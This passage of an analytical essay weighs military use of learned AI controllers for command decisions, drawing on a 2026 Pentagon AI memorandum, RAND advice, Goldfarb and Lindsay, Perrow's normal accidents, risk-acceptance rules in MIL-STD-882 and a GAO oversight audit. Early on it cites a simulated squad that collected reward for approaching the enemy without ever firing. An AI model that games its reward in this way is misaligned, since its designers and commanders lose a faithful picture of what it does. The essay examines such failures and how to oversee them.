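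Premise 5 is the weakest as a general claim. A controller may be useful because it avoids a larger loss, and in the DASH-3 experiment the best tool made far fewer unsound plans than the people did. If a staff really is that much worse than the tool, refusing the tool also leads to deaths. The premise could be true of the reserve but false of the crossing site, and most of the disagreement about learned controllers in command is about how often it is true.

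### Moving fast

The AI strategy memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January (Department of War, 2026) rejects premise 5. Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, that speed wins it, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its designers and users intend. The simulated squad that collected reward for approaching the enemy but never fired was badly aligned in this sense.

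Several orders follow from this view:

- Commanders should get the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and a supplier's ability to manage this becomes a main criterion for buying.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers", a list that includes test and evaluation. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in law.
- A project called Agent Network will develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", a kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it.

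The strategy therefore covers decisive choices. The board could presumably also waive the requirements in the Pentagon's manual for testing AI, because the manual is not a statute.

*The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the Navy has since adopted the same trade-off between speed and alignment. It also reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million a day in June 2026.

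Hegseth argues in part that the military learns faster from early use than from study, because operators report problems within days, developers fix them, and the force improves faster than the enemy can adapt. This argument is sound where failures are frequent, visible and minor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* makes a similar case with examples of that kind, such as drafting contracts in hours instead of weeks and predicting when aircraft will need maintenance. A clerk who receives a bad draft notices, complains and loses an hour, but when a commander commits the reserve against a feint, the force loses the bridgehead and the commander may never learn whether the controller, the map or bad luck was to blame.

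Hegseth's memorandum orders measures of mission impact, so Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* goes too far in saying that the department measures success "not by reliability or performance" but by the rate of adoption. But the memorandum requires no measure of how often a system is wrong, and the monthly reports to the deputy secretary are to focus on how fast projects deploy and how short their cycles are. The closest it comes to requiring an error measure is a benchmark for "model objectivity", which is meant to keep out models with ideological tuning.

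### Starting with narrow uses

Bunch and colleagues advise the Pentagon to consider applying narrow AI to smaller problems before it pursues broad AI for complex ones. They expect this to carry less risk and see it as a way to "bootstrap" the training of broader systems later. They say the Pentagon should understand the limits of reinforcement learning, and where it beats existing technology, before relying on it at all. They also doubt that the Pentagon can hire and keep enough specialists, because private companies pay them so well.

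An army following this advice at the river might begin with a controller that schedules fuel, then add one that assigns drones, and wait several years before letting software propose crossing sites. Each step would produce data and give officers practice in spotting the controller's mistakes. Bunch and colleagues do not rule out broad systems, and they differ from Hegseth mainly on the order of the steps and how much an army should know before taking the next one.

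But success in narrow uses is weak evidence of success in broad ones. A thousand correct fuel loads are almost no evidence that a controller would recognise a feint, because that takes a different skill and the opponent is trying to deceive it. An army can also end up with a broad system without deciding to build one. If one tool calculates fuel loads, a second uses them to produce the march table, and a third uses the table to recommend a start time, three narrow controllers are jointly making a decisive choice, and nobody may have tested them together.

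Language models also complicate the advice. The RAND study concerned reinforcement learning, where developers choose how broad a system to train. A general language model is broad from the start, and the same model can draft a contract or a theatre campaign plan. To begin narrowly with such a model, an army has to restrict what its staff use it for, which is harder to enforce than a limit built into the software.

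### Machines predict, commanders judge

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper and so makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Georgia Tech's explanation of their work divides a decision into four components: data about the situation, a prediction based on the data, a judgement about how best to act given one's goals and values, and the action itself.

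The decision about the reserve shows why a prediction isn't enough. Let q be the chance that the main attack is coming. Let L be the harm if it comes and the reserve is still on the near bank, and W the harm if the commander sends the reserve across and no attack comes. Committing the reserve is the better choice when

qL > (1 − q)W,  which is the same as  q > W / (L + W)

Suppose the controller correctly predicts a 30 percent chance of attack. A commander who thinks losing the bridgehead is four times as bad as wasting the reserve should commit the reserve at any chance above 20 percent, and so sends it. Another, who thinks it only twice as bad, should commit it only above 33 percent, and so holds it back. They give opposite orders because they disagree about how bad each outcome would be, and more data about the enemy would not settle that.

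A controller trained by reinforcement learning recommends "commit" rather than presenting its advice in this form, and the ratio of L to W is already implicit in the reward that a designer wrote months earlier. On this view, the designer has taken over part of the commander's job. An army could return that part to the commander by having the controller report q and letting the commander weigh L against W, but this only works if q is well calibrated and the commander has time to think.

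In their earlier Brookings paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines may be able to replace people where a problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful, but they consider such situations rare in war. Calculating fuel loads would probably qualify, while deciding how to use the reserve would not.

The abstract quoted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) also describes two expected side effects. Forces that adopt AI will tend to become more complex organisations, because they need people to manage data and judgement across many tasks, and that data and judgement will become attractive targets. An enemy who can't defeat the controller's predictions can put out decoys to spoil its data, or try to confuse the commander about what is worth protecting. The gain in premise 5 is then smaller than a test without an enemy would suggest.

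### Accidents whatever the safeguards

The most pessimistic position comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of a study of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that if a system is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident, however careful the operators are. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see at the time. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safeguards may not prevent such accidents, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

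Perrow also described a dilemma for managers. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when parts of a system interact unexpectedly, but a tightly coupled system needs strict drill under central control, and it is very hard to run an organisation both ways at once.

Scott Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar site in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack was running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. The test was meant to make the warning system more dependable. Sagan found many such close calls, and found that commands often learned little from them because people had reasons to play down their own errors.

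A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying what researchers call "high-reliability organisations", which had far fewer accidents than expected. On an aircraft carrier, for example, jets land in quick succession on a crowded deck, close to fuel and bombs. Crews train constantly and check each other's work, the most junior sailor can stop a landing, and in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem.

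The dispute bears on how much a headquarters can achieve by being careful, although neither side was writing about learned controllers. The carrier's methods depend on practice. A deck crew handles thousands of landings, so its members see small mistakes and correct them, but a brigade may commit its reserve across a defended river only once in a commander's career. Exercises can supply some of that experience, as long as a junior officer who questions the controller gets the same respect as a sailor who stops a landing.

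Perrow's theory that complex, tightly coupled systems eventually have serious accidents is limited as a guide to action because it gives no accident rate. A commander needs to know whether "eventually" means once in ten operations or once in ten thousand. The theory is also hard to test, because a long safe period can always be explained by saying that the accident hasn't happened yet. Its claim that safeguards add risk by adding complexity is too sweeping, since the F-16's automatic recovery system added a part to the aircraft and has saved a dozen pilots.

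The two properties are still useful for sorting decisions. Choosing a crossing site three days ahead is loosely coupled, because there is time to send a scout. If a sensor report changes the controller's advice and that advice becomes an order within two minutes, the chain is tightly coupled. If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that adopting AI makes organisations more complex, loosening the coupling in that chain becomes more important.

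### Compared with what?

The four positions differ partly because they are based on comparisons with different alternatives. Hegseth compares adopting a controller now with falling behind an opponent. Bunch and colleagues compare it with using existing technology. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare it with having a staff use machine predictions but make its own judgements. Someone who follows Perrow would compare it with using a simpler system that has fewer ways to go wrong.

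For a particular decisive choice, the controller should be compared with the best the headquarters could do without its recommendation, given the same staff, time and reports, and ordinary software for maps and fuel. The comparison would be biased toward the controller if that staff were hurried and working on unfamiliar data, or against it if they were assumed never to tire.

### The cost of waiting

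Delay can mean that an order reaches the reserve too late or that the army gets a useful tool too late. Hegseth's warning about moving slowly is mostly about delay in getting tools to the army.

A simple calculation shows when it is worth waiting to test a controller before using it. Suppose a brigade loses 10 percent of its operations without a controller, 5 percent with a good one, and 20 percent with a bad one. Nobody knows which kind the army has, but six months of testing would show which.

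| Chance that the controller is good | Risk if used at once | Risk while testing | Average risk after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.5% | 10% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 11% | 10% | 7% |

In the second row, using the controller at once is worse than having none, so the army should test first. In the first row, Hegseth has a point, because testing makes results 3.5 percentage points worse per operation for six months and then only one point better. If operations are evenly spread over time, the controller has to stay in service for 21 months after the test to make up for that loss.

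No version would stay in service that long if a new model arrived every month. With 30 days of use per version, the test would have to take less than nine days to be worthwhile. That limit applies only if the brigade has no controller during the test. If it can keep using the previous version, which has passed, it loses much less by waiting, and there is little reason to skip the test.

The harm from delaying a controller to test it also depends on when war comes. In a quiet year, the delay does almost no harm, because there are few operations for the controller to improve. Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which means treating every delay as if it happened in wartime. The war with Iran began seven weeks after the memorandum, so this was less far-fetched than it may have sounded, but nobody can plan a six-month test around a war they don't foresee.

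### If the enemy has one too

An enemy with its own fast controller can make a human staff's decisions arrive too late. In the earlier estimate for the reserve, the controller was wrong 3 percent of the time and review caught one error in five, so 2.4 percent of its advice was wrong and passed review. Suppose the staff alone chooses wrongly 1.5 percent of the time, but its order may also come too late.

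| Situation | Staff alone | Controller with review |
|---|---|---|
| Slow enemy: staff late 0.5% of the time | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Fast enemy: staff late 5% of the time | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| Fast enemy who can also mislead the controller (error rate 10%) | 6.4% | 8.0% |

The figures are invented, and they assume that the reviewed advice always arrives in time. Against the slow enemy, the commander should rely on the staff. Against the fast enemy, the commander should rely on the controller, although it is no better than it was against the slow one. If the fast enemy has also learned to mislead the controller, the staff is again the better choice, even though its orders arrive late.

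An enemy's use of AI strengthens the case for adopting it where the enemy's speed leaves the staff no time to decide, but it hardly affects choices the staff can make days in advance. It may also create opportunities, because the enemy's controller handles some situations badly too, and an army could gain more by finding those situations than by matching the controller's speed. It is often hard to tell from outside how much speed an opponent has gained, since heavy spending on AI doesn't show that the resulting systems work.

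### Who may accept the risk

The US military has formal rules about who may accept a risk, centred on MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. The current version is 882E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Engineers use a risk matrix to turn each hazard's severity and probability into a risk level. An official must then accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to it.

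A separate rule, Instruction 5000.88, names the officials. It dates from 2020, and the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still listed it without changes in September 2026.

| Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| High | The service's top acquisition official |
| Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Medium or low | The programme manager |

The U.S. Air Force's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), which took effect on 4 July, renamed the middle post in that service. A representative of the users must also agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The brigade commander at the river is not on the list. Acquisition officials accept the hazards of the equipment, often years ahead, and the commander separately accepts the risks of the operation. The Army's guide for commanders counts mission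 failure among the worst outcomes, but to use the guide, a commander needs to know how often the controller is wrong.

The engineering standard's categories fit a learned controller poorly, starting with severity. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the base text of 882E, defines severity by death, injury, environmental damage and financial loss. Failing to take the ridge isn't on the list, so if bad advice left it to the enemy without a casualty, the result could rate as "negligible". The top category, "catastrophic", covers both a single death and the loss of a brigade. The text also defines a mishap by its "unintentional" harm, so it's arguable whether soldiers killed by the enemy after bad advice count at all.

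Probability is just as awkward, because the standard expresses it over the life of an item. Suppose a controller makes five decisive choices in each of ten operations over its life, and every error goes uncaught and kills someone. At an error rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one fatal error over the 50 choices is 39 percent. Under the standard's sample figures, anything above 10 percent is "frequent", and a frequent hazard of catastrophic severity is a high risk. To reach the "remote" level, below 0.1 percent over its life, the controller could be wrong only about twice in 100,000 choices. Showing this would take about 150,000 trials without an error, and the result would apply only until the controller was updated or an enemy found a weakness in it.

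For software, the standard also rates how much control a program has. This rating and the severity together determine how rigorously engineers must examine the program. Software that acts by itself gets the strictest treatment. A planner that only informs a human decision would probably count as "influential", one of the lowest categories. If the staff accepts nearly everything the planner recommends, the planner has much more control than this rating implies.

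The standard's ranking of ways to reduce risk fits learned controllers very well. It puts removing the hazard by design at the top and procedures and training at the bottom, and it advises against relying only on procedures and training for catastrophic or critical hazards. Having an officer review every recommendation is a procedure, so under this ranking, a programme that offers review as its only safeguard for a decisive choice has not done enough.

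The Pentagon knows that the standard needs improvement. DeLuca and Vega report in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that a technical group found 62 gaps in it, and that the Air Force would draft a new edition if the services agreed to keep the standard. A slide in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar from the Pentagon information centre DSIAC, describes current safety requirements as "likely not adapted to AI-enabled systems".

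### The GAO audit of October 2026

An official can sensibly accept a risk only if someone has measured it and continues to monitor it. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the Pentagon's capacity to do both in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The department has had ethical principles for AI since 2020 and calls its approach to applying them Responsible AI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads this work, and the services and agencies carry out most of it.

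The short-staffed office that Oliverio described is the central office's division for Responsible AI, which had three of its ten posts filled in February 2026. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting out who does what or how often it should meet. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete.

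Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, or 126 for each filled post, and thought the real number was higher. The ratio exaggerates the problem because the services have their own people for this work, but local oversight also seems uneven. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* describes a survey of ten services and agencies, each reporting on one use of AI. Four respondents said their offices had not identified operational risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use. The Air Force's respondent said suppliers' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data and algorithms.

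GAO cautions that ten cases can't represent the whole department, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025. The answers about monitoring still matter for two of the four positions. Hegseth's plan to learn from early use requires somebody to notice the failures, and Bunch and colleagues' plan to build up from narrow uses requires somebody to record how the narrow systems performed.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staffing shortage. The department agreed to both by email, and neither recommendation has a completion date.
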